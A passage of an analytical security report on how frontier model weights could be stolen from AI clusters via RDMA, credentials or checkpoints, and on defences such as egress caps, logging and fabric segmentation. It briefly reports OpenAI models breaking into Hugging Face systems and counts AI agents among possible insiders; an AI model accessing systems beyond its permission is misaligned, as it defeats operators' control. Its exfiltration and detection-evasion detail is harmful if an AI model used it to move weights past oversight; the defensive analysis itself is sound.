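| 10 megabits per second | A strict limit on outbound traffic | 9.3 days |
| 31 kilobits per second | The covert channel in *TunneLs for Bootlegging* | About 8 years |

Moving the data within the cluster is therefore the quick step, and it may also be hard to detect. *Securing RDMA for High-Performance Datacenter Storage Systems* lists unauditable data accesses among the problems that RDMA brings to storage. An operator could still count the traffic at each switch, but a terabyte is a small amount on a fabric that legitimately carries that much every few seconds.

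If the operator restricts outbound traffic, a thief who can read every shard is still limited by the difficulty of getting the weights out of the cluster. If the cluster instead has a fast and poorly monitored internet connection, the whole theft could be finished in an afternoon, and the only real obstacle is getting read access to all the shards.

This is the reasoning behind an egress limit, a cap on how much data can leave a protected area in a given time. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* compares a model's size with the total data its inference servers must send out over the model's lifetime. If that total is not much larger than the model, an operator can allow enough traffic for normal use while making the theft of the weights take a very long time. The cap would work even if the intruder had complete control of the inference servers, and it is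 relatively simple to enforce because there is no need to identify stolen data.

Even under a looser cap, the thief has to share bandwidth with real users. If legitimate traffic uses 9 of the 10 megabits per second allowed, a thief who wants to avoid disrupting the service has only 1 megabit per second left, and copying the model takes 93 days instead of 9.3.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) apply this idea in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for resisting the most capable states. Machines with direct access to the weights sit in a "weight enclave", an isolated network inside a single building. Hardware at its edge caps the outbound rate, and the operator sets the cap according to the model's size and the expected attackers. Because hardware enforces the cap, it should hold even if nobody notices the theft. Anything too big for the cap has to leave on encrypted physical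 media, including the developer's own transfers between enclaves. The drafters say this could make training across several sites impractical, and they list it as an open question.

The draft depends on the assumption that models are much larger than the outputs that must cross the boundary. Where this is false, Thiergart and colleagues say the operator needs other controls. They also suggest ways to keep the outputs small, such as removing a model's written-out reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave, or sending out only summaries of results.

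By a rough calculation, the assumption may hold for a cluster that serves only a developer's own researchers, but not for a large public service. To stretch the theft of 1 TB to a year, the cap would have to be about 250 kilobits per second, which allows roughly 8,000 tokens a second at around four bytes of text per token (a word or part of a word). That might be enough for the researchers. A public service in which a hundred million people each read a thousand tokens a day sends out about 1.2 million tokens a second, so it would have to divide the work among some 150 enclaves. An intruder who got into several could then take a different part of the model from each.

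Compression weakens the cap further. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) points out that ordinary compression methods have to let a model run quickly, while a thief can accept recovering the weights very slowly. Without that constraint, the researchers made the weights much smaller, and they estimate that a theft that would have taken months might take days. An operator who bases a cap on the uncompressed size of its model would therefore overestimate the protection. The thief would presumably have to compress the weights before they reached the cap, which takes computing time on a machine inside the protected area and gives the operator another chance to notice.

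RAND reports a "heated debate" among the experts it interviewed over whether such limits are worth having. Some thought that limiting the output of systems with access to the weights was extremely useful and would hardly affect legitimate work, while others thought it ineffective and very harmful to that work. RAND doesn't report the detailed arguments, but judging by the calculation above, each side could be right about a different kind of cluster. A cap looks practical for a model that only a developer's own staff use, but much less so for one that serves the public at scale.

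A bandwidth cap also protects only large files. In a later report on research secrets, RAND notes that algorithmic insights can leak through a conversation or a visible screen. A limit of 250 kilobits per second would barely slow a thief who wants to know how a developer trained its model rather than to steal the model itself.

To protect the weights, the cap has to cover every route out of the protected area, including the fabric. If an operator limits its internet connection but extends the fabric to a storage system or a second cluster outside the boundary, a thief could move the whole terabyte there in 20 seconds, then send it onwards from a machine with no cap.

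## Easier routes for an intruder who has reached the fabric

An intruder who can send RDMA requests already has some access to the cluster, and that access usually opens other routes to the weights. RDMA attacks therefore matter little if the intruder controls a machine with weights on it, because better routes are available. They may matter more if the intruder controls only a less trusted machine on the same fabric, where there may be no better route.

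An intruder can use ordinary routes that any security team knows, such as reading memory on a machine they control, copying a checkpoint from storage, or using credentials (passwords, keys and access tokens) that people and programs have left accessible. They can also tamper with the software that a job runs. With more access, they can use the scheduler, which decides which jobs run where, or the management network.

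A checkpoint is usually the best target. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a think-tank study of gaps in existing standards, calls a checkpoint a portable copy of the model. It contains every shard, with labels, so a thief who copies it doesn't have to find the weights in memory and put them in order.

Credentials can also be cheap to steal. RAND reported in 2024 that a phishing service that could get past multi-factor authentication cost about $400 a month, while a software flaw unknown to its vendor cost between $10,000 and $2.5 million. An RDMA attack on a model server doesn't appear to be for sale, so a thief would have to develop one.

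| Foothold | Ordinary routes it opens | What an RDMA attack could add | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Files the account can open, credentials in shared folders, escape from the job's container, data left in accelerator memory | Memory on a distant weight server that accepts the job's connection | Useful only if the account can't already read the weights |
| Neighbour | Credentials and storage on the captured machine, ordinary services on other machines | Memory on weight servers that share the fabric | Possibly decisive if the machine holds no useful credentials |
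| Weight-host | Weights in local memory, the server's own access to checkpoints | Shards on other servers, a quiet way to move data | Little |
| Controller | Jobs run in other users' names, access to storage, control over how servers start | Almost nothing, unless the intruder controls only the fabric | Very little |
| Hardware | Unencrypted traffic on the captured link | Weights that never cross that link | Real, but this foothold is hard to get |

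### Control of a machine that holds weights

Someone with full control of a weight server can directly read the portion of the weights stored on it. Jain and colleagues concede that their memory scrambling doesn't prevent this, because the server's address mappings show where the data was moved.

Getting the shards on other machines is harder for this intruder. In the earlier example of a one-terabyte model on two servers, they have half the model and need the rest. Each server has to load its part of the model when it starts. If it uses a credential that covers the whole checkpoint, the intruder can use that credential to fetch the other half.

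An intruder may also be able to get the weights through the job's own software. Some serving systems let a new server copy weights from one that is already running. An intruder on a legitimate server in such a system could request the memory addresses and keys as a new server would, then copy the weights over RDMA without defeating any of its protections.

An operator could close both routes by giving each server a short-lived credential for its own shard and by restricting which servers can request a copy. The intruder might then fall back on an RDMA attack on the other server, provided that server has registered its weights for remote reading.

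### Control of the scheduler or the management network

An intruder at this level has even less use for RDMA. Guo and Tomlinson place the job scheduler, identity management, and storage and network provisioning in one management zone. Someone who controls that zone can typically run a job as a user who is allowed to read the weights, or grant themselves permission.

The management network also reaches the baseboard management controller on each server, a separate processor that administrators use to monitor and restart the machine remotely. The controller works independently of the operating system and can change firmware and start-up settings. Guo and Tomlinson cite research that found several kinds of flaws in these controllers, including ways to cross from the controller into the server. The Foundation for American Innovation calls the management systems a "blast radius multiplier" because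 one compromise there can spread across a cluster.

This route can attract attention, because changing how a server starts normally requires a restart, which interrupts the job. After the restart, however, the server loads the weights again, now under the intruder's control.

The one exception at this level is an intruder who controls only the fabric's central controller. They can change which machines can reach one another, but this gives them no permission to open files or log in to servers. An attack that turns network reach into memory access is therefore more useful to them than to an intruder who controls the scheduler.

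### An ordinary user's job

Whether an intruder with a stolen user account has an easier route than an RDMA attack depends mostly on whose account it is. If the account has permission to read the weights, the thief can copy a checkpoint and doesn't need to attack RDMA memory. The more accounts have that permission, the more likely it is that a stolen one does. Some of the experts RAND interviewed wanted to cut the number of people authorised to access the weights to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

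Guo and Tomlinson also count autonomous AI agents among the possible insiders. An agent that runs code on the cluster starts from much the same position as a user, and the first thing to check is again which files it has permission to access.

An employee without access to the weights, or an outside tenant, has fewer choices. Guo and Tomlinson describe two that don't involve RDMA. A malicious job might break out of its container or virtual machine and reach the host's memory. It might also read what the previous job left in an accelerator's memory, if the operator failed to clear it. Both require the intruder's job to run on the right machine, and the second yields weights only if that machine recently held a model. The job is unlikely to run on such a machine if the company serves its large models on dedicated machines.

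An RDMA read has an advantage over a container escape because the intruder's job can run on a different machine from the target. However, it needs the same conditions as Rothenberger and colleagues' unauthorised read, above all a server that accepts the intruder's connection.

A mistake could sometimes give the intruder part of what they need. Zhu and colleagues warn that misconfiguration, overly broad memory regions or a leaked remote key can let one tenant read another's data. A key found in a shared log file is another stolen credential, although the key alone isn't enough. Zhu and colleagues suggest using keys that expire quickly and cover little memory, which would make a leaked key less useful.

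### A low-trust machine on the same fabric

RDMA is most worrying when an intruder controls a machine that does not handle the weights but shares a network with machines that do.

A server that prepares training data processes files from outside, so it is more exposed to malicious input than a weight server would be. Guo and Tomlinson's reference design for an AI data centre puts data preparation in the same computing zone as training and inference. The server doesn't need access to the model, and a sensible operator gives it none. An intruder who takes it over gets documents and a connection to the fabric. A machine that runs untrusted code for AI agents could be in a similar position if it's on the same fabric.

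On rented hardware, the low-trust machine may belong to another customer. Jain and colleagues say that cloud tenants share network segments and that their traffic may cross the same switches. A customer who rents a whole physical server often has full administrative control of it. If the provider has not separated tenants on the fabric, an attacker may therefore be able to gain the neighbour foothold just by renting a server.

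This intruder doesn't already have a better way to get the weights than an RDMA attack, because the captured machine holds neither the weights nor credentials for them. A successful RDMA read could turn a minor breach into the loss of a model. A firewall in the weight server's operating system would not stop the read, because RDMA traffic doesn't pass through the operating system.

An intruder on the same network as a weight server can also try ordinary attacks. The server may run a login service, a monitoring program or a web interface that the captured machine can reach. RAND counts almost 30,000 critical software vulnerabilities reported over the previous decade, many of which let an outsider take control of a system. One unpatched service on the weight server would give the intruder everything in the server's memory, whereas replies to forged RDMA reads normally go to the genuine client.

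RDMA is probably the better route only if the weight server exposes few other services to the fabric and its RDMA software leaves the necessary memory open. Both conditions are plausible, since a developer may remove ordinary services from its weight servers but leave broad RDMA access in place because the model needs the fabric to run at full speed.

### Control of a cable, switch or adapter

An intruder who has tapped a cable can copy whatever crosses it. If weights cross the cable unencrypted, the intruder can wait for the next transfer, though the wait could be long if the cluster only serves a fixed model.

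An intruder who controls a switch can read the keys and connection numbers in passing requests. If the switch is on the path between a weight server and a legitimate client, the intruder can also read replies to that client. Access to these replies removes the main obstacle to stealing data with forged reads. In principle, the intruder could then fetch weights that would otherwise have stayed in the server's memory, which passive listening can't do.

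An intruder could also steal weights indirectly by altering traffic. Taranov et al., who designed the encrypted protocol sRDMA, point out that when a system sends program code over RDMA, an attacker who can change the packets can insert their own code. Some weight-transfer systems send compiled code along with the model. If the receiving server doesn't check that code, an intruder on the path might gain control of the server and read the weights with administrator access.

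But switches are hard to take over. Operators configure them through the management network, so a remote intruder who takes over a switch often already has access to the controller and the easier routes that come with it. An intruder who controls only the switch is more likely to have tampered with it physically or in the supply chain, which Guo and Tomlinson associate with state-backed attackers, among others.

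Malicious firmware on a weight server's own adapter may be able to read the server's memory directly. It can also survive a reinstallation of the operating system, so an operator who discovers an intrusion and rebuilds the server might not remove the intruder.

### What a remote read leaves behind

The best argument for the RDMA route is stealth. Storage systems can log who opens a checkpoint, schedulers keep a history of jobs, and servers record logins. A remote RDMA read can avoid leaving any of these records on the victim's side.

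*A Double-Edged Sword* (Tsai and Zhang, 2019) stresses that software handling ordinary network messages can identify the sender, but can't tell afterwards who was responsible for a remote read or write. *Securing RDMA for High-Performance Datacenter Storage Systems* also warns about this unauditable access.

Reads are even harder to notice than writes. A server could compare regular snapshots of its memory to see whether something had changed, but a read changes nothing. Tsai and Zhang built a privacy system on this property. It lets a customer read encrypted records from a storage company's server without the company learning which ones. When half the reads used RDMA, the system ran about twice as fast as a conventional design that hides every access by shuffling data.

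Tsai and Zhang's privacy system works only if the storage company can't watch the network. They think the same assumption is reasonable for attacks in shared data centres, because capturing packets requires special privileges and administrators usually forbid it. But an AI developer that owns its cluster also owns the switches, so it can watch the traffic, and a thief can't assume that it isn't.

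In Xing and colleagues' Bedrock system, switches log RDMA requests, including the connection, the memory address and the type of operation. They don't record the data that follows, and they group several requests into each log entry, so the logs are far smaller than the traffic. Investigators can search the logs for unexpected reads. Bedrock protects RoCE networks, not InfiniBand, and it assumes that the switches are trustworthy, so it wouldn't help against an intruder who had taken over a switch.

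A theft can be hard to spot even with a log. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that monitoring methods that work on company networks may be impractical at the speeds of an AI cluster. A theft may also look much like a legitimate weight transfer, so the identity of the machine reading the memory is a better clue than the volume of traffic. For example, a server that prepares training data has no reason to read a weight server's memory, and an operator can look for such pairs of machines without inspecting the contents of their traffic.

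Setting up an attack can leave traces as well. Opening an RDMA connection involves software on the server, even though later reads don't. Xing and colleagues describe an attacker who guesses remote keys one after another and reconnects after each failure. The adapter rejects a bad request without notifying the application, but the server can record the long series of new connections. Bedrock counts how many different keys each machine tries and blocks the machine after a set number.

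On the three older generations of Mellanox adapters that Tsai and Zhang examined, the keys were predictable enough that an attacker could need only a few guesses, which would be much harder to detect than many.

RDMA's stealth helps an intruder only after a break-in, and its value depends on the route it replaces. It is a clear advantage over opening a checkpoint on a storage system that logs every access and raises an alarm. The advantage over using stolen credentials is smaller, because that access would look like authorised work in the log. For an intruder who already controls a weight server, the benefit is moving the data without an entry in the server's software logs.

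### Skill, crashes and the way out

RDMA attacks are stealthy but difficult. The thief needs to know which adapters the cluster has, how its software registers memory and which machines hold the model, whereas using a stolen password requires little knowledge of the cluster. A mistake about any of these details can make the attack fail, and the thief may have no way to test the attack on the real system without being noticed.

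RDMA's obscurity protects a developer less against a state than against a criminal group. According to RAND, well-funded attackers reuse the tools they develop, so each later operation costs much less than the first. A state could also buy the same adapters, install openly available serving software and practise on its own equipment. The protection from obscurity is getting weaker because, according to Guo and Tomlinson, AI is lowering the barrier for attackers and helping them develop new exploits quickly.

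Forged traffic can also shut down a connection if it contains an invalid request. An intruder using their own connection loses only that connection, but one forging packets on someone else's may cut off a server that is part of a large training job. Guo and Tomlinson warn that the failure of a single machine can halt a run that has been going for weeks, which would likely attract attention.

Still, a crash doesn't necessarily expose the thief. According to Guo and Tomlinson, hardware in the largest AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, so engineers may blame a broken connection on faulty equipment. The Foundation for American Innovation observes that lost computing time complicates decisions about containment and recovery. A team under pressure to restart an expensive job may not set the failed machine aside for investigation. The restart itself is more likely to set the thief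 back, because it may change the keys, addresses and connections they had worked out.

The thief also has to get the weights out of the data centre, which is the slower step. Guo and Tomlinson describe dedicated machines that move data between a data centre and the outside, where operators can monitor transfers and, in high-security centres, limit their speed. These controls apply equally whether the thief copied the weights from a checkpoint or used RDMA to read them from another server's memory.

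The exception is again the low-trust machine. A server that downloads training data may have a better internet connection than any weight server, and another tenant's machine may have a connection that the developer can't monitor at all. In these cases, the RDMA read itself carries the weights past the developer's controls. The RDMA route is therefore most useful to an intruder who starts from a low-trust machine, because it could provide access to the weights and also solve part of the problem of getting them out.

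### When the easier routes are closed

The case for ignoring RDMA attacks depends on the easier routes being open, and developers are supposed to close them. RAND describes how in its scale of security levels, which runs from SL1 (protection against amateurs) to SL5 (protection against the highest-priority operations of the most capable states). At SL2, a developer gathers its copies of the weights onto a limited number of monitored systems. At SL3, it keeps them on dedicated devices, and authorised staff can use them only through software that makes copying difficult. Each step removes checkpoints and credentials that an intruder could have used.

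None of these steps necessarily changes how the weight servers treat RDMA requests. RAND warns that investment against one category of attack does not make up for gaps in another, and gives the example of an otherwise secure developer that loses its model because a less secure copy exists. Weights in memory that a low-trust machine can read would be similar to that copy.

How much priority RDMA security deserves therefore depends on how well a developer has protected everything else. Securing the fabric would do almost nothing to prevent a theft if hundreds of employees can download a checkpoint. It deserves serious attention once only a handful can and the developer expects attackers with the time and money to study its cluster. That developer could start by listing the machines that can reach a weight server over the fabric but hold no credentials for the weights, because an RDMA flaw would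 add the most to the harm an intruder could do from those machines.

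## How models and clusters have been compromised in practice

So far, the argument that an intruder usually has an easier route than RDMA has been based on how clusters work. Real incidents provide a partial check on that argument. In most of the cases below, people used access they already had or logins they had stolen, and no account of these cases describes an attack on RDMA.

In five of them, a model or technical secrets left an AI developer's control.

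| Date | Developer | What got out | Access used |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to April 2023 | Google | Over 2,000 pages on AI chips, networks and software | An employee's own account |
| October 2022 | NovelAI | A model and its code | A data breach |
| Early 2023 | OpenAI | Details of how its technology works | An intrusion into a staff forum |
| March 2023 | Meta | The weights of LLaMA | A download for approved researchers |
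| January 2024 | Mistral | A compressed copy of an older model | A customer's early access |

### Leaked models

Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA language model to approved researchers in February 2023. On 3 March, about a week after Meta began taking requests, someone posted the model on the forum 4chan, according to Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. The files spread over BitTorrent, which passes copies directly between users' computers, so Meta could not practically recall them. In a letter published as *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (Senator Josh Hawley's office, 2023), two US senators called the release's protections "seemingly minimal" and asked how many researchers Meta had approved. The leaker was presumably an approved researcher, or got the files from one, and so did not need access to Meta's cluster.

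The Mistral leak began around 28 January 2024, when an anonymous user posted a model called miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to VentureBeat, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked an old model. The copy carried a watermark, which may have helped Mistral trace it but didn't prevent the leak. It was also quantised, meaning it stored the weights less precisely to save space. Even so, one machine-learning scientist described it as among the best open models available, if not the best. A thief who has trouble moving a full-size model might well settle for a quantised copy.

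RAND cites these two incidents when it writes that at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had leaked irreversibly. Both developers had already given copies to outsiders, so the leaks support RAND's warning about less secure copies but are weak evidence of how well either company guarded the weights it kept to itself.

NovelAI, which generates stories and images, had kept its model private. After the breach, its owner, Anlatan, sent GitHub a takedown notice about pages that linked to its "model and development code". Anlatan had already caught the same user distributing them once before. This case is closer to a theft from a developer's own systems, but NovelAI's image generator was built on a publicly available model and was far from the frontier.

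### Insiders and intruders at AI companies

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential documents for almost a year and uploaded them to a personal account on Google's cloud service. According to the US Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the documents covered Google's AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and the SmartNIC, a custom network card for Google's AI supercomputers. The Justice Department's account doesn't mention model weights.

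The network card documents are the most relevant to RDMA. Outsiders can't easily buy and study an adapter that a company designs for its own use, so internal documents would help a thief prepare to attack one. Ding had a different plan, and told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

An egress limit would not have stopped him. Even at 100 kilobytes a page, 2,000 pages would pass through the earlier example's cap of 250 kilobits per second in under two hours.

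A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August the judge let the theft convictions stand but threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors hadn't proved that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government (The Next Web, *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*). Ding was sentenced to one year minus one day, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). By October he was appealing, and the US State Department had sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

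Outsiders have also broken into AI companies without any reported theft of weights. In early 2023 someone got into an online forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their work and stole details about the design of its technology. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024) reports that OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public, and the story came out the following year. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. They reached some internal datasets and service credentials, though Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with public models.

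### Break-ins at shared supercomputers

Scientific supercomputers, where RDMA first came into use, are the closest comparison to a shared AI cluster.

In May 2020 a wave of intrusions forced supercomputing centres across Europe to cut off outside access. As many as nine German machines may have been affected, according to WeLiveSecurity (2020), and the Swiss national centre shut out external users while it investigated. Silicon UK's *Supercomputers Across Europe Shut Down After Crypto-Mining Attacks* quotes an advisory from the security team of the European Grid Infrastructure, which coordinates research computing in Europe. The advisory described an attacker "hopping from one victim to another using compromised SSH credentials", meaning logins for SSH, the standard way to access a remote machine. *Supercomputers hacked across Europe to mine cryptocurrency* reports that the stolen logins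 appear to have belonged to university members with legitimate access.

News of the attack spread partly through informal channels. Davenport's *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* gives a timeline of the response at a British university. The timeline shows that at 23:23 on a Monday, the manager of the university's own machine, who was on paternity leave, forwarded an email about problems at ARCHER, then the UK's national supercomputer.

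The attackers got user access at one centre after another with other people's logins. ReDMArk's unauthorised read starts from the same level of access, so that part of an RDMA attack may be fairly easy to obtain, at least at institutions with many outside users. But the advisory says the attackers wanted processor time to mine cryptocurrency, which an ordinary account already provides. They had no reason to read anyone else's memory, so their choice of method is not evidence of whether an RDMA attack would have worked.

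An alleged theft from China's National Supercomputing Center in Tianjin is more informative, because that intruder wanted data. In February 2026 an account called FlamingChina posted samples from what it said was a collection of more than 10 petabytes. Yee writes in *A hacker has allegedly breached one of China's supercomputers* that the centre serves over 6,000 clients and that the samples seemed to come from a wide range of them. A person claiming to be the hacker told a researcher that they had entered through a compromised VPN (a service for connecting to a private network from outside) and used a network of automated programs to extract the data over about six months. CNN, which published the article, couldn't verify the person's claims, but several experts thought the samples looked genuine.

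Ten petabytes is 10,000 times the size of the one-terabyte model in the earlier example. Moving that much data in six months requires an average of about 5 gigabits per second, a speed at which the model could be copied out in less than half an hour. Dakota Cary, a consultant at the security company SentinelOne, told CNN that the hacker seemed to have spread the transfer over many servers so that no single flow looked large. Cary didn't consider the method particularly remarkable. If the hacker's story is true, someone took many tenants' data from a shared supercomputer by ordinary means, and the centre either didn't limit its outbound traffic or set the limit far too high to prevent the theft.

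### Distillation as a substitute for theft

A rival developer may not need to steal weights, because it can train its own model on a stronger model's answers. This method, called distillation, requires only the access that paying customers have, though a company that the provider won't accept as a customer has to disguise its requests.

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation. MeriTalk lists them as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of interactions since at least late 2024. Their advisory also describes which models each company targeted and how it hid its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. CyberScoop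 quotes the agencies' view that distillation is "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

The amount of data is small compared with a model's weights. Ten billion tokens, at about four bytes each, come to 40 gigabytes, less than one accelerator's 62.5-gigabyte shard of the example model. An egress limit can't block this traffic without also blocking customers, because the traffic consists of the answers the developer sells. Segmenting or encrypting the fabric wouldn't help either.

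Unlike theft, distillation gives the copying company a new model that imitates the original on the kinds of questions the company asked, and the company still has to pay for training. In April the White House official Michael Kratsios said that these campaigns let foreign companies release models that "appear to match" American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A model can appear to match another on popular tests and still be worse at unusual or difficult work. Distillation also requires access to the original model's answers, so it is little help against a model that a developer uses only internally.

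Distillation is probably good enough for a company that wants a cheap competing product, so an expensive attack on a cluster's memory would make little sense. A state that wants an unreleased model, or an exact copy to study for weaknesses, still has a reason to steal the weights. Distillation therefore probably reduces the number of likely weight thieves, but the remaining ones include those best able to develop an RDMA attack.

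### What the absence of known RDMA attacks can show

The lack of an RDMA attack among these cases is evidence against such attacks only to the extent that one would have become public.

Before such a theft became public, someone would have to notice it and identify RDMA as the route, which is difficult when the target server keeps no record of remote reads. A developer could learn that its weights had been stolen and never find out how. It might also keep the theft private, as OpenAI reportedly did with the break-in at its staff forum.

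Many of the cases above came to light because the person responsible wanted an audience or a buyer. The LLaMA and Mistral leakers posted the models for anyone to download, and the Tianjin hacker advertised the data for sale. An intelligence agency that planned to run a stolen model itself would not publish it or offer it for sale.

If each theft independently has a probability *p* of becoming public, the chance that *n* thefts all stay hidden is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose there have been three RDMA thefts. If *p* is 50%, all three would stay hidden only 12.5% of the time, so the absence of public reports would be fairly good evidence that they hadn't happened. If *p* is 5%, all three would stay hidden 86% of the time, so the absence of reports would be very weak evidence. These values are illustrative, but the higher one may be closer to the truth for criminals who sell what they steal, and the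 lower one for states.

Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND adds that most advanced intruders go undetected for years, and concludes that counting only detected operations would systematically understate how feasible and frequent advanced attacks are. The experts also disagreed much more about what the most capable attackers could do than about what weaker ones could do. An RDMA attack on a frontier developer would most likely come from the most capable group.

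The absence of public cases is reasonable evidence that criminals don't commonly use RDMA attacks, but poor evidence about whether states have used them.

It is even less useful for comparing RDMA with other ways to steal weights, because none of the incidents above is a confirmed theft of a closed frontier model from the servers that run it. If there had been fifty such thefts and none had used RDMA, that would suggest that thieves preferred other routes.

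A developer could produce better evidence by logging RDMA requests on its own fabric for a year or more, looking for reads that no legitimate job explains, and publishing the results even if it finds no such reads.

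## How network segmentation changes the risk

An operator can block the most worrying case, an attack from a low-trust machine, by dividing the RDMA fabric into segments and keeping that machine out of the segment with the weight servers. This works even if the remote keys are easy to guess and the serving software accepts any connection, because forged requests from that machine never reach those servers.

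Segmentation does little against intruders who have stronger access to the cluster. An intruder on a weight server is already inside the segment, and one who runs the fabric's controller can change the segment's boundaries. Against other intruders, the value of segmentation depends largely on how many machines must share a segment for the cluster to work.

### Admission to a RoCE fabric

RoCE runs over Ethernet, so operators can separate machines with virtual LANs (VLANs). The switch gives each port a label and carries traffic only between ports with the same label.

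Oracle says it also requires each server to authenticate through 802.1X, a standard for admitting devices to a network, before joining the fabric. The switch then sets up the server's port for the cluster chosen by Oracle's control plane, the software that assigns machines to customers. The customer must create the server inside a "compute cluster" and then run an Oracle tool that configures the authentication, according to Red Hat's *Configuring Infiniband interfaces for RoCE on Oracle OCI bare metal shapes*.

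The authentication system sits outside the fabric that carries tenants' RDMA traffic. The switches enforce this separation, so a tenant with full control of a server can't remove it by changing the server's software.

Network segmentation stops someone who rents a server in one cluster from sending forged requests to another. 802.1X, which checks the identity of the machine on each switch port, should also stop a stranger who plugs a machine into a spare port. Neither stops an intruder who takes over a server already on the network, because that server still has valid credentials.

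### InfiniBand partitions

InfiniBand divides the fabric into partitions, which work much like VLANs, but it has no equivalent of 802.1X. Every data packet carries a 16-bit partition key. Fifteen of the bits identify the partition, which allows 32,768 values, and the remaining bit gives the type of membership. A full member can exchange packets with anyone in the partition, while a limited member can exchange them only with full members. The subnet manager gives each adapter a list of its partitions, and a program on the server can choose only from that list.

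Unlike a remote key, another tenant's partition key doesn't normally help an intruder who learns it, because the equipment checks whether the sender's port belongs to that partition.

The adapter makes this check, and the switch it is connected to can make it too. Oracle's switches check packets going both to and from a server. NVIDIA's guidelines indicate that the subnet manager gives the switch port a partition list only if the operator has enabled enforcement there.

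Enforcement in the switch is valuable because the sending adapter sits in a machine that the intruder may control. An intruder who took over the adapter through a flaw like those that became public in July 2026 could presumably make it put any partition key in its packets. The receiving adapter checks the key only against its own list, so it would accept a forged key that matched. A switch with enforcement turned on would drop the packet, because it checks the key against the list for the port the packet came from.

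### Oracle's defences against tenants with root access

The most detailed public account of securing partitions is a 2026 post by Nikhil Shetty in Oracle's blog series *Behind the Scenes with OCI Engineering*. Oracle was adding InfiniBand to clusters of NVIDIA's GB200 accelerators. It rents these clusters as bare metal, so each customer gets whole physical servers and root access to them. Oracle therefore had to assume that a customer would try to misuse the InfiniBand adapter.

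Every adapter and switch belongs to the default partition so that the subnet manager can reach them. If tenants' adapters were full members, they could all communicate with one another there, whatever other partitions the operator had set up. Oracle makes every tenant's adapter a limited member, so it can reach only the subnet manager through that partition. Each server is also a full member of a separate partition for its customer's cluster.

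Forged identities were harder to deal with. The subnet manager assigns an adapter to partitions based on its GUID, a 64-bit hardware identifier. Oracle found that someone with root access to the adapter can change its GUID. NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Multilayered Security Protects Data Centers and AI Workloads* describes GUIDs as hard-coded and says this makes spoofing "nearly impossible", but NVIDIA's technical guidelines warn that the subnet manager shouldn't trust the identity an untrusted adapter reports.

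When two adapters report the same identifier, the subnet manager may disable both, which cuts off an innocent customer. The danger to weights is greater if the genuine machine is switched off, because the subnet manager would then detect no duplicate and might admit the impostor to the victim's partition. *Vulnerability Assessment of InfiniBand Networking* (Schmitt, Graham and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2012 experiment that gave an adapter the identifier of a machine that was offline. Schmitt, Graham and colleagues considered this unrealistic, since an intruder can't usually shut down someone else's server. In a rental cluster, though, servers also go offline for repairs.

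Oracle addresses this with a fixed map of the fabric. It records the identifier of every switch and adapter while testing the racks in the factory, then gives the subnet manager a file that lists each link and the identifier expected at each switch port. If a different identifier appears at a port, the subnet manager disables that port but not the genuine machine's. Oracle updates the file automatically when it replaces hardware.

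Management packets need separate protection because the partition check doesn't apply to them. The subnet manager uses these packets to configure switches and adapters over the same fabric that carries tenants' data. A tenant who could imitate the subnet manager might therefore rewrite the partitions.

Schmitt and colleagues tested part of this on a small network of three computers and one switch. From an ordinary computer on the fabric, they could cut off the subnet manager so that a standby would take over, which took about ten seconds. They didn't build a malicious replacement. They used generic equipment and software, so the result is weak evidence about a fabric with Oracle's protections.

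Oracle protects each device with a 64-bit management key, and the device ignores any attempt to change its settings without that key. According to Oracle, most operators use one key for the whole fabric, so a single leak would expose every device. Oracle gives every switch and adapter its own key and replaces the keys daily, the interval NVIDIA also recommends.

InfiniBand lets a device stop enforcing its management key if the subnet manager doesn't respond for a set time, so that an operator can recover from a failed subnet manager. Because the key may not always be enforced, Oracle also has the adapter's firmware block the server from sending subnet management packets. Oracle locks this setting with a private key before handing the server to a customer, and the adapter accepts only signed firmware. Tenants can still send some other kinds of request to the subnet manager, but Oracle limits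 the rate so that they can't overwhelm it.

This is Oracle's own account of a product it sells, without outside test results, but it is useful evidence of how much work is involved. Oracle says it found mostly high-level overviews that didn't answer practical questions. It had to join the InfiniBand Trade Association to read the specifications and ask its hardware supplier about undocumented details. NVIDIA's public guidelines, last updated in May 2025, recommend most of the same measures, but administrators have to turn many of them on.

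### Missing and misconfigured barriers

Other providers have been less careful. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports on tests of 32 clusters from 25 providers between April and July 2026. "Neoclouds" are companies that mainly rent out GPUs. The researchers, who rate these companies for the research firm SemiAnalysis, could see information about other tenants in several ways, including through InfiniBand partition and management keys that providers had configured wrongly or not at all.

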